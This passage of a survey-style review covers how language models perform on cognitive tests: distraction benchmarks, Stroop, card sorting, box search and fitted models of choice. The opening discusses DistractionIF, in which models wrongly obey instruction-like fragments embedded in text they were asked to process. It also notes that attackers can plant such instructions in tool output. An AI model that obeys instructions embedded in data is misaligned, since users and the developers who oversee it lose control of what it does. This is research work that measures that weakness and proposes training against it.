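The distractors so far either state something or mean nothing, but other irrelevant text looks like a request. A draft that a user wants translated might contain an editor's note such as "revise this paragraph", or a leftover label such as "Output as JSON". The model should translate this text along with the rest rather than obey it. These leftovers are not malicious, but attackers can exploit the same weakness by planting hostile instructions in the output of an agent's tools.

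*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from such cases. Each item combines one task, such as translation or extracting names and dates, with a text that contains three instruction-like fragments. A response passes only if it carries out the task, follows none of the fragments and has the right format. GPT-4o grades the responses, and Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments for each of several representative models.

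When Qwen3 models answered without reasoning first, the larger ones did worse. The average pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models overinterpret the text. In their account, a small model processes the text as one block of data, while a large one separates the main body from notes about what to do with it, then follows the notes.

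The 66% pass rate is surprisingly high for such a small model, because passing also requires doing the task. The judge may have been lenient about the quality of the work, which would favor a model that copies most of the text.

Reasoning before answering made dense Qwen3 models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, more likely to follow the fragments. It helped all three mixture-of-experts versions, in which only part of the network is active for each token. One of these has 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the largest dense version, so size alone can't explain the difference.

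Su and colleagues looked for the cause in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They took 131 cases in which the largest Qwen3 model had failed every criterion and measured how surprising its responses were to smaller versions, compared with correct responses:

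robustness margin = perplexity of the distracted response ÷ perplexity of the correct response

The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Su and colleagues conclude that the difference between following the fragments and ignoring them is smaller for larger models.

A simpler explanation may be that larger Qwen3 models assign lower perplexity to the distracted responses because a closely related Qwen3 model wrote them, whereas Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. Measuring the perplexity of the largest model's successful responses would help test this. The perplexity ratio is also a poor guide to what a model will do. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a ratio of 1.3 would still make the correct one about 250 billion times as probable.

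Su and colleagues propose reinforcement learning as a remedy. They trained Qwen3 8B on 2,000 new items, with a reward equal to the share of the five criteria that a response met. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text came in one message, the only layout used in training. It rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the developer's standing instructions, and from 63.4% to 66.3% when the text came one message before the task. Scores on two general tests of instruction following did not fall.

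Training therefore works, at least on items from the same generator, but it raised the robustness margin only from 1.45 to 1.51. The trained model passed about 69% of the time on average, more than the smallest Qwen3 model, which had a far larger margin. So the margin does not explain the improvement.

### One distractibility score or several

Model size affects distraction by inert text differently from distraction by instruction-like text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also tested the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but with various kinds of distracting context. Larger versions generally lost less accuracy, although the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions did about equally well. DistractionIF shows the opposite trend in the same family. A ranking of Qwen3 models by distractibility would therefore depend on the distractors used.

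The effect of reasoning before answering also varies. It reduced the damage from made-up words in GPT-4.1 but increased the damage from stray instructions in the smaller Qwen3 models. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning models were about as robust to degraded images as the models they were built from, with an average gap of only 1.3 points, but they were consistently more sensitive to meaningful, distracting content in the images.

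Distractors that resemble the relevant material can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the task. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, replacing dissimilar distractors with similar ones lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies and from 87.8% to 79.7% on math. On a third task, labeled CONTEXT, the same change raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8%.

The effects of different inert distractors partly overlap. The ten intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues found with factual questions also mattered in math and medical tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared made-up words with random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions, and found some overlap in the questions on which GPT-5.4 tended to change its answers. The average correlation between types of text was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These correlations are too weak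 for tests with one type of inert text to reliably identify the questions that another type would affect.

None of these studies tested a large set of models on both inert and instruction-like distractors and correlated the two scores, which would directly test whether resistance to distraction is a single trait. The opposite trends within Qwen3 suggest that the correlation could be weak or even negative, so a developer whose software handles retrieved documents would need to test for both kinds of distractor.

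## Response conflict, rule switching and search

Most of the irrelevant text in the previous tests did not suggest a particular wrong answer. Sometimes, though, the wrong answer is habitual or was correct a moment ago. Psychologists call the ability to override such answers executive control and count it among the executive functions. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (Vazquez, 2023) lists the three core functions as working memory, inhibitory control (suppressing an automatic response) and cognitive flexibility (adapting when circumstances change).

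Researchers have used three tasks in particular to look for executive control in language models. In the Stroop task, the participant names the ink color of a word that spells a different color. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant works out a sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes. In a spatial search test, the participant looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one.

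Researchers disagree about what these tests measure, even in people. MindBlog's *Executive Function* (2026) summarizes an article by Kroupin and colleagues, who argue that card sorting, rule switching and backward digit span may largely measure a skill learned at school, where children constantly work with arbitrary information out of context. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks a universal human faculty.

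High scores can mislead too, because models have probably read about famous tests. Vazquez gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move stacked disks, and all of them found the shortest solution. On a disguised version with a different stacking rule, no model averaged more than 0.62 out of 1 for efficiency, while five programmers averaged 0.94. The study was very small, but the same concern applies to Stroop and card-sorting tests.

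### When the word and the color disagree

CogBattery's Stroop task gives the color as a written label, so models don't have to read an image. Hou and colleagues report these averages for 54 models and for people who did the original task:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and color agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct when they disagree | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers with the word when they disagree | 37.6% | 4.2% |

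Conflict between word and color lowered accuracy by 37 points for models and by 5 points for people. When the two disagreed, models were wrong 44.5% of the time, usually because they gave the word instead of the color. Other errors made up only about 7% of answers, close to the error rate when word and color agreed, so nearly all of the extra errors came from reading the word.

This tendency appeared in every model family but was much weaker in the largest models. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, conflict raised the error rate by 4 points more than it did in people (95% interval −3 to 14), and only three of the nine showed more interference than people. But Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend across the full range of sizes, so the evidence that interference shrinks with size is only suggestive.

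A model that reports the word instead of the color may be failing to suppress an automatic response, or it may have misunderstood which feature to report. CogBattery's minimum-performance check can't separate these explanations, because a model can pass it by reading the word. A model that gave the word on almost every conflicting trial would probably be doing the wrong task, as some models did in n-back. Weak control would be a more likely explanation if a model switched between the word and the color. An average of 37.6% could come from either kind of model, or from a mixture of the two.

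The results of CogBattery's other two tests of control also need careful interpretation. In the flanker task, the participant reports which way a central arrow points and ignores the arrows around it. Conflicting neighbors raised the error rate by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 points in people, a difference that was not reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models beat chance even when all the arrows pointed the same way. Conflict could add few errors for most of the others, which pulled down the average. Among those 18, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than in people.

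In the go/no-go task, models wrongly answered PRESS on 25.4% of the trials that called for holding back, compared with 21.4% for people. This difference was not reliable either. The nine largest models never made the mistake, but they faced none of the time pressure that makes the task hard for people.

### Long Stroop lists in images

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), later published in PNAS Nexus, found that leading models failed the Stroop task as the list of words got longer. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed almost completely on longer lists.

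In an example from the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. It recognized the Stroop task but still got three of the ten words wrong.

Patel told PsyPost that the task was fitting because the success of language models rests on the transformer's attention mechanism. He said human attention has three overlapping systems: alerting, orienting and executive control. Patel and colleagues conclude that the artificial architecture lacks executive control.

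Falling accuracy on long lists is not enough to support that conclusion. To name the colors of 40 words in an image, a model has to find each word, identify its color and keep its place. If it skips one word, most of the answers after that will be wrong, whether or not the words conflict with their colors. A good control would be an equally long list of colored shapes or meaningless letter strings. Words that match their colors would be a poor control, because a model could get them right just by reading the words.

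The large models in CogBattery showed only slightly more interference than people when they received one written item at a time, which also counts against a purely architectural explanation. If those models can resolve the conflict on single items, the failure on long lists must also depend on something else, such as the image, the length of the list or both.

### Sorting cards by a rule that changes

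In the card-sorting test, the participant matches a card to one of four others by color, shape or number of symbols. The experimenter says only whether each choice is correct. Once the participant has found the rule, it changes without warning. Perseveration means continuing to use a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong.

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues gave six open models this test, a flanker task and a set of memory tests. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. On the operation span memory test, they scored between 92% and 99%, compared with roughly 53% for people.

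The card-sorting test had 102 cards, and each rule applied for 10 to 15 turns. People typically choose correctly 70% to 80% of the time. All the models did much worse, and they improved little while a rule stayed the same. Some prompts even told the models to keep their rule after "correct", try another after "incorrect" and ignore all but the latest feedback.

The models also scored below published human norms on the flanker task. De Langis and colleagues therefore suggest that other executive functions, rather than working memory, are the bottleneck for language models. Two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models did better on the flanker task but not on card sorting.

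The contrast between memory and control is less clear than the title suggests. High memory scores partly reflect copying from the prompt. Six models are also too few to show that memory and control are unrelated. When researchers tested newer and larger models on card sorting, most of the deficit disappeared.

That evidence comes from NeuroCognition, the set of three clinical tests that Haznitrama and colleagues ran on ten models and compared with small groups of people. Its card-sorting test changes the rule after five correct choices in a row. The easy version uses three rules, each twice. The hard version adds background color as a fourth. If a participant needs gᵢ cards to complete rule i, and there are N rules to complete, the score is:

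score = (1 / N) × sum of 5 / gᵢ over the completed rules

Even excellent players rarely reach 1, because they usually make at least one error after a hidden rule change. Someone who guesses the first rule immediately and makes one error after each of the five changes in the easy version scores (1 + 5 × 5/6) / 6, or about 0.86.

On the easy text version, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85. The eleven participants averaged 0.82 without a record of earlier turns and 0.86 with one. The best models are therefore close to the practical maximum, so the test can't distinguish well between them. The prompt listed the possible rules and included an instruction to keep one until it failed, and the models could reason before each choice.

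Two further measures help to explain low scores:

perseverative response rate = choices that follow a ruled-out rule / choices made when at least one rule is ruled out

failure to maintain set = errors after acquiring a rule / all choices after acquiring it

A model counts as having acquired a rule after three correct choices in a row. These are the results for four models on the hard text version, which has eight rules to complete:

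| Model | Score | Cards needed for first rule | Rules completed | Perseverative responses | Failure to maintain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.31 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 68% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.23 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 51% | 48% |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.10 | 63.1 | 0.9 | 21% | 43% |

GLM 4.5V found the first rule as quickly as GPT-5 and never lost a correct rule once it had acquired it. It struggled with rule changes, and about two-thirds of its eligible choices followed a rule that the feedback had already excluded. This is clear perseveration, and errors in reading images can't explain it because the cards were described in text. GLM 4.6V struggled to find even one rule. Qwen3-VL both returned to excluded rules and abandoned correct ones. GLM 4.5V and Qwen3-VL had fairly close total scores, which would not have revealed the difference between them.

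### Searching boxes without going back

Success in NeuroCognition's search test depends partly on luck, so Haznitrama and colleagues do not simply count the guesses. Each time the player finds a token, another appears in a box that has not yet held one of that type. The hard version has 12 boxes and two types of token, which makes 24 tokens to find in at most 144 guesses. The score is:

score = (tokens found / tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

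A player makes an avoidable error by opening a box whose tokens have all been found, reopening a box they know is empty, or naming a box that does not exist. On the hard text version, o4-mini found all 24 tokens but made 15 avoidable errors in about 79 guesses, so it scored 1 × (1 − 15/79), or 0.81.

People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. A record of their moves helped them most on the hard text version, raising their average score from 0.84 to 0.97. Everyone who answered a questionnaire afterward blamed their errors on forgetting. The models always had this record, yet some still reopened boxes. Qwen3-VL opened boxes that could no longer hold a token an average of 19 times per game. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute people's errors to memory and the models' errors to difficulty using information they already have.

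This holds for some models on text but not for the best ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on the hard text version. Haznitrama and colleagues base their conclusion partly on GPT-5's results on images, but its score there rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when written information accompanied the image. This suggests that GPT-5 could use the information well but had trouble getting it from the image.

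### Misreading an image or losing track

One version of the search test gave all ten models images of the boxes, and most did very badly. Several models that had done well on text scored near zero on the hard image version, whereas people with a record of their moves averaged 0.96. Haznitrama and colleagues divide the errors into two groups. A state-tracking error is choosing a box that is exhausted or known to be empty. A grounding error is choosing a box that doesn't exist or replying without a readable answer.

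The table shows average scores and errors per game in the hard version:

| Model | Text score | Text: state-tracking errors | Image score | Image: state-tracking errors | Image: grounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 0 | 0.79 | 24.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 | 25.0 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 44.0 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 7.3 | 125.0 |
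| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 12.3 | 0.005 | 8.0 | 127.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 15.0 | 0.005 | 32.0 | 99.7 |

Grok 4.1 Fast searched almost perfectly when the boxes were numbered in a text, so its poor image score doesn't show that it can't search systematically. On images, it mostly guessed places where there was no box. Better image reading or a written list of the boxes might fix this, but better planning would not. Its low count of state-tracking errors on images isn't evidence of good control, because it rarely opened a real box and so had few chances to make them.

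The split is less reliable for the stronger models. A model that confuses the positions of two boxes may open the wrong one, and the scoring then records a state-tracking error even though the cause was misreading. GPT-5 made 25 recorded state-tracking errors per game with images alone, 0.7 when the images came with text, and none with text alone. Most of its apparent tracking failures probably came from misreading the image.

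Gemini 2.5 Pro needs another explanation, because it still made about 53 state-tracking errors per game when the images came with text. The image versions required grid coordinates, while the text version used box numbers, so the model may have had trouble tracking coordinates. A text version with coordinates would help separate trouble tracking coordinates from trouble reading images.

Unreadable replies count as grounding errors, but they are a separate problem. GLM 4.6V gave no readable answer in about 63 of its 64 turns in the easy image version and scored zero. It could still use images to some extent, as its results on Raven's Progressive Matrices show. In this third NeuroCognition test, the participant chooses the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. GLM 4.6V chose correctly 36% of the time, ahead of GPT-5 at 28% but far behind the human average of 81%. Its zero on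 the search test therefore reflects trouble following the answer format more than poor vision or control.

The scoring of image-based card sorting has no separate category for misread cards. Every answer is a number from 1 to 4, so a model that mistakes a color still appears to have chosen a card by some rule. Suppose the current rule is color and a model misreads a red card as green. It may pick a card that happens to match the red card's shape. If feedback has already ruled out shape, that choice counts as a perseverative response.

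This could explain why some models seem to have poor control only when they see images. On the hard text version, o4-mini made no perseverative responses and never lost a rule after acquiring it. On images, its perseverative response rate was 35% and its rate of failure to maintain set was 44%. Grok 4.1 Fast showed a similar change. Since the rules and feedback were the same in both versions, the models most likely had trouble reading the cards. Asking them to describe each card before choosing would test this directly.

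A model's ability to read images also affects how human-like it appears. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the search and card-sorting conditions by their difficulty for models and for people, then compared the rankings. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, against a human median of 0.79). The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Images made little difference to people but were the main obstacle for many of these models, so a low correlation does not show that a model has a different kind of executive control.

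### Whether notes help

To test whether a clear summary helps models use the task history, Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes that restated the situation on every turn. In the search test, the notes listed which boxes had held a token and which ones the model had opened. The average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.16 on the hard text version). Notes helped somewhat more in card sorting with images, where the result on the hard version was close to significant (p = 0.052).

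The search average conceals large differences. Three of the eight models that received notes on the hard text version had already scored above 0.95 without them and could hardly improve. Three of the other five gained substantially:

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5V | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

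Each score is an average of only three games, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a useful effect for weaker models. The two GLM models probably improved partly because they gave fewer unreadable replies. These fell from 43 to 14 per game for GLM 4.5V and from 33 to 1 for GLM 4.6V.

The notes were also ambiguous. One read "Opened boxes: 12", meaning the model had opened box number 12. In its reasoning, the model first took this as the total number of boxes opened, then decided it probably referred to box 12. Clearer notes might have helped more, so the small average benefit is weak evidence that the models could not use a good summary.

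## Estimating hidden behavioral parameters with cognitive models

In the card-sorting test, GLM 4.5V kept choosing by rules that the feedback had already excluded. A participant might do this because feedback barely changes its estimate of which rule is right, or because it tends to repeat its last choice whatever it has learned. Counting errors can't separate these explanations. Psychologists try to separate them by fitting a cognitive model, a few equations that turn what a participant has seen so far into a probability for each possible choice. The unknown quantities in the equations, such as a learning rate, are called latent parameters. Researchers can't observe them directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the recorded choices most likely.

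### Fitting a model of choice

The researcher starts with a task in which different parameter values should produce different choices. A common example is the two-armed bandit, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs.

The next step is to write down how the participant learns and how it chooses. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the value of the chosen arm moves part of the way towards the latest reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far:

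new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The softmax rule then turns the values of arms A and B into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and a low β means noisy choices. When β is zero, the participant picks at random, and when it is very large, the participant almost always picks the arm with the higher value.

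Suppose both arms start at 0.5, and the participant chooses A and wins 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. With β = 5, the probability of choosing A again is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75)), or 0.68.

To fit the model, the researcher calculates the probability of each recorded choice under one pair of values for α and β, then multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the pair with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian fit also takes into account which values were plausible beforehand, and gives a range of credible values for each parameter. In a hierarchical version, the parameters of all participants come from a shared distribution, which makes the estimates more stable for participants with little data.

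A best-fitting pair of parameter values exists even when the equations are wrong, so the researcher also fits rival models, such as one in which the participant tends to repeat its last choice. The fairest comparison uses choices left out of the fitting, because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the original data. Finally, to test parameter recovery, the researcher simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to them and checks whether the estimates match the known values. This tests the estimation method but can't show that the equations describe the real participant.

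### Why parameters trade off

Recovery can fail because different parameter values may predict the same choices. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the value of A only to 0.55 after the first win, but with β = 15 the probability of choosing A again is still 0.68. After one win, only the product of α and β matters, and it is 1.5 in both cases. Longer histories pull the two participants apart, as this calculation for arm A shows (B stays at 0.5 throughout):

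| Results from A so far | P(choose A), α = 0.3 and β = 5 | P(choose A), α = 0.1 and β = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 68% | 68% |
| Two wins | 78% | 81% |
| Ten wins | 92% | 99% |
| Ten wins, then two losses | 48% | 93% |

It would take roughly a thousand choices after two wins to distinguish 78% from 81% reliably, but only a handful after the two losses. An experiment in which the better arm never produces a loss may therefore run for many trials and still provide little information about the learning rate.

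### CogBench and its ten metrics

Coda-Forno and colleagues brought these methods to a large group of language models in CogBench. They ran seven psychology experiments as text on 35 models and derived ten behavioral metrics, separate from the score that participants try to maximize:

| Experiment | Metric | How CogBench calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence | Fit of a generalized Bayes' rule |
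| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration | Regression on the first free choice |
| Bandit whose better arm switches | Metacognition | Match between stated confidence and accuracy |
| Four interleaved bandits | Learning rate; optimism bias | Fit of the Rescorla–Wagner model |
| Two-step task | Reliance on a model of the task | Regression on repeated choices |
| Money now or later | Temporal discounting | Count-based score from 0 to 19 |
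| Balloon game | Risk taking | Average number of attempts to inflate |

Directed exploration means choosing the less familiar option to learn about it, and random exploration means choosing less consistently when there is time to benefit from what is learned. Optimism bias is the learning rate after better-than-expected results minus the learning rate after worse-than-expected ones.

The two-step task tests whether a player uses knowledge of how the task works. A spaceship bound for planet Y arrives there 70% of the time and otherwise lands on planet X. Suppose a player takes the ship to Y, lands on X by chance and finds treasure. A player who only repeats rewarded actions will take the ship to Y again. A player who uses a model of the task will take the ship to X, because it is more likely to lead back to the treasure.

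Only four of the ten metrics are parameters of a cognitive model in the strict sense: the two weights in the urn task, the learning rate and the optimism bias. The discounting score, for instance, mostly measures how readily a participant takes the sooner of two sums, and 4 of its 19 points come from questions about inconsistent preferences. A fitted discounting model would instead estimate a discount rate, k. In the common hyperbolic version, the present value of a sum is its amount divided by 1 + k × delay. A participant who is indifferent between $500 now and $550 in 12 months has a k of about 0.008 per month.

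CogBench's main findings are that models with more parameters scored higher across the tasks and relied more on a model of the task, and that models trained on human feedback had better metacognition and behaved more like people overall. How much more like people depends on the measure. On a two-dimensional map of the ten metrics, models with this training looked about twice as similar to people as models without it, but in the original metrics their average distance from people was only 11.7% smaller.

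Both findings come from comparing existing models, not from an experiment that varied one feature at a time. All 35 models are now old, and more than half were versions of Llama 2, although the regressions account for model family. The sizes of some closed models were estimates.

The metrics were also sensitive to prompts. Asking five models to reason step by step raised their reliance on a model of the task by 65%, and asking them to identify the general principles first raised it by 119%. CogBench includes no parameter recovery check, so it is unclear how accurately its learning rates could be estimated from runs of 96 choices.

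### Choice noise without random choices

CogBench ran every language model at a sampling temperature of zero. Sampling temperature is a setting in the software that picks each token from the probabilities the network has computed. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always lead to the same choice. The inverse temperature β, despite its similar name, is an estimate that a researcher infers from choices, and it can be low even when the sampling temperature is zero.

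For a player that makes no random choices, β measures how well the value equations describe its behavior. If a hypothetical player always chooses the arm with the higher value, its choices become more likely under the model as β increases, so there is no best estimate and the fitting software returns whatever upper limit the researcher has set. A player that alternates between the arms on every trial is also predictable, but a model based only on value fits it best with a β near zero, which seems to indicate pure randomness.

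A real algorithm shows the same effect. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a softmax model to Upper Confidence Bound, a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated value and an uncertainty bonus. Its exploration involves no randomness, but when they increased the bonus, the fitted β fell steadily, as if the algorithm were choosing more randomly.

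CogBench's label "random exploration" has the same problem. One version of Llama 2 scored higher than people on it, but the model ran at temperature zero, so its choices could not have been random. They must have followed some rule that the regression did not include.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek at sampling temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in every condition. In one task, both arms gave a reward 25% of the time. People split their choices about evenly, but at temperature 0 each model chose the same arm on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs. The models usually began with the first-named arm, X, and an early win there was often enough to keep them on it. Total reward didn't reflect this preference because the arms were equally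 good, so it stayed near 25.

The fitted learning rates in this task were low, between 0.09 and 0.22. Wang, Ward and Zhang capped β at 5, and its fitted value was above 4.99 at every sampling temperature. They interpret this as genuine determinism rather than an effect of the cap.

A rough calculation suggests that the cap distorted the fit. The value of an arm that gives a reward 25% of the time fluctuates around 0.25, while an untried arm stays at its starting value of zero. With β = 5, the model then gives about a 78% chance of staying with the familiar arm. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after about 97% of losses. The fitted equations can't reproduce that rate without a higher β or a separate tendency to repeat choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding such a tendency to test whether the high β is real.

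The learning rate estimates were highly reliable across runs, whereas the reliability of β was about zero because β hardly varied. The learning rate estimates could still be wrong despite their reliability, because with β stuck at its limit, only the learning rate could change to fit differences in behavior between runs.

Raising the sampling temperature made Gemini's choices look noisier. In a task where one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini at temperature 2 had a fitted β of about 0.93 and switched arms after 51% of losses and 32% of wins. GPT-4.1's fitted β stayed close to the cap even at temperature 2.

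### The same models in two bandit tasks

Zhang and colleagues' bandit study goes further in checking its method. It compares language models with existing data from people in two tasks. The simple task has two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The harder one has four arms whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds, so a neglected arm may have become the best. In the most complete of their choice models, each arm gets a score, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

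score = β × [estimated value + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if chosen last time, otherwise 0)]

A positive φ means that the participant seeks out arms it is unsure about, which is called directed exploration. A positive ρ means that it tends to repeat its last choice. The fits in the rigidity study did not account for this tendency to repeat.

The recovery check simulated 100 players of the four-armed task. The true group average of φ was 0.879, and the fit returned 0.872, with a 90% interval from 0.831 to 0.914. The fit recovered the averages of β and ρ almost as accurately. But all the simulated players had parameters typical of people, and the ordinary language models had negative values of φ in this task, outside the range the check covered. The published check also does not include the ten-round task.

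The estimates changed a lot with the task. In the simple task, basic models such as GPT-4o mini showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Asking them to think out loud generally made their exploration more like people's. OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting exceeded the human level of directed exploration. But in the four-armed task, o3-mini and the other reasoning model stayed well below that level, even with more reasoning.

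So a language model's estimated directed exploration can change from one bandit task to another. The change could come from the number of arms, the drifting payoffs, the length of the game or the fit of the choice model. No single choice model was best for all the language models, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same one throughout to keep the comparison simple. They describe the estimates as projections of behavior onto an interpretable scale and don't assume that the language models think as people do.

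They also fitted each task separately, without running the stronger test of using the values from one to predict choices in the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that their metrics hold outside the experiments for language models, let alone that they predict unsafe behavior or add anything to a general capability score.

### Gathering evidence and using it

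In a bandit task, every choice both earns a reward and provides information. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by scoring only the player's final answer. The player sees four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time, and the others do so half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one.

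The best possible player is right 67.8% of the time, so the researchers can say where a participant loses ground. Sampling loss is the gap between the best possible player and a player who makes perfect use of the evidence the participant gathered. Inference loss is the gap between that perfect use and the participant's actual answers. People were right about 61% of the time, roughly level with the best language model, GPT-5 mini, but they lost accuracy in a different place:

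| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

To explain these losses, Guiomar and colleagues fitted an evidence-accumulation model, in which a participant adds up evidence from successive observations before deciding. One parameter describes memory. In a forgetful participant with forgetting rate f, an observation made k rounds ago has the weight:

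weight = exp(−f × k)

With f = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts for only 37% of its original strength. A negative f represents stubborn participants, who give the earliest evidence the most weight. Another parameter, κ, sets how decisively a participant turns accumulated evidence into a final answer. With perfect memory, no bias and κ = 1, a participant who considers a button 60% likely to be the biased one names it 60% of the time. With a very high κ, the participant always names the button it considers most likely.

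This study checked its model more thoroughly than the others. The fitted model predicted unseen games better than a simple baseline for people, for the optimal player and for all 36 combinations of language model and reasoning setting. The baseline used only how often each participant chose each option, so it was fairly easy to beat. In a harder test, games simulated from the fitted parameters reproduced the differences between participants well, with correlations of 0.95 for inference loss and 0.75 for sampling loss.

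Guiomar and colleagues report that they could recover known parameters from simulated data, except that the memory parameter is hard to estimate for participants who choose almost at random. The evidence hardly affects these participants' choices, so the choices contain little information about which evidence the participants remember.

Extended reasoning brought memory closer to perfect accumulation and made final choices more decisive. It cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points across eight models, but sampling loss by only 3.0. The parameter κ alone accounted for 63% of the differences in inference loss between language models. The cognitive model's fit suggests which part of the task reasoning helps with, while accuracy on the final answer would show only that it helps.

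There is also tentative evidence from the internal activity of one model, gpt-oss 20B. In an example game, the evidence first favored button C and later button A. With low reasoning effort, the fitted equations indicated that the model still favored C, and its internal activity stayed near the pattern associated with C. With high effort, both the fitted preference and the activity shifted to A. This is a correlation in a single game, and the researchers did not alter the activity to test whether it drives the choice.

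The best-known evidence-accumulation model in psychology needs response times as well as choices. In the drift diffusion model, described in *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), evidence X wanders up and down until it hits one of two boundaries, each standing for a response:

change in X = drift rate × time + random noise

A high drift rate produces fast, accurate answers, while widely spaced boundaries produce slow, careful ones. A language model's response time depends on hardware, so it is weak evidence about such a process. Researchers have therefore asked whether the number of reasoning tokens could be used instead.

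The results so far conflict. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B used more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer, even after controlling for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found such a link for o4-mini on made-up words but no general correspondence across reasoning models. Guiomar and colleagues avoid the problem by modeling only choices.

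### Risk parameters and poor fits

Cognitive models of risky choice have worked least well with language models. The most common is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. An amount x has the subjective value x^σ if it is a gain and −λ × |x|^σ if it is a loss. A σ below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means that losses weigh more than equal gains. A third parameter, γ, describes how people distort probabilities.

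Typical human estimates are σ = 0.67 and λ = 2.63. A coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50 has a positive average payoff, but a person with these values should turn it down, because the gain counts for about 22 and the loss for about 36.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the theory to seven language models by maximum likelihood. They then checked whether it described the choices well enough for the parameters to mean anything. The mean error is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of choices. The pseudo-R² measures the improvement over random guessing, where 0 is no improvement:

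| | σ | λ | γ | Mean error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
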